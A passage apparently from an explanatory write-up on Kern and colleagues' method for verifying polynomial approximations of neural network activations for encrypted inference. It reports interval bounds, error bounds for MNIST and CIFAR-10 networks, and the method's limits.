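3. For the next layer, treat the polynomial as the original activation plus an unknown error between −e and e.

Kern and colleagues prove that, for every allowed input, each hidden value of the resulting network stays in its interval. If the values entering one layer are in their intervals, the polynomials err by at most e, and the next layer's intervals are already wide enough to include this error.

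The approach works at degrees far higher than the verifier by Abad Rocamora and colleagues can handle. One of the MNIST networks has four hidden layers with polynomials of degree 119, so its outputs have a degree of about 200 million in the inputs. The range analysis avoids that polynomial by using the original activation, whose slope stays bounded. This isn't possible for a network that is polynomial from the start, because it has no original activation to use.

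Kern and colleagues also bound how far the polynomial network's outputs can be from the original network's. They say an earlier method, which used Lipschitz constants to estimate how errors spread, may be conservative. They instead track the difference between the two networks through the layers. For the MNIST network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, no output differs by more than 0.00031 for any allowed input. The polynomial network therefore gives the same label wherever the original network's margin exceeds 0.00062. With ReLU the bound is 2.93, because polynomials approximate its sharp corner poorly.

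These bounds cover only the polynomial approximation. Encryption also adds noise, which Kern and colleagues measured on samples but did not bound. The guarantee on the outputs also weakens for larger networks. For their larger CIFAR-10 network with GELU and polynomials of degree 247, the hidden values provably stay in their intervals, but the bound on the output difference is 18.64. The gap between two scores could therefore shrink by about 37. The original network's scores on the dataset range from −14.7 to 20.3, a span of only 35, so the bound does not guarantee the label of any image in the dataset. On the test images, accuracy fell only from 77.3% to 75.1%.
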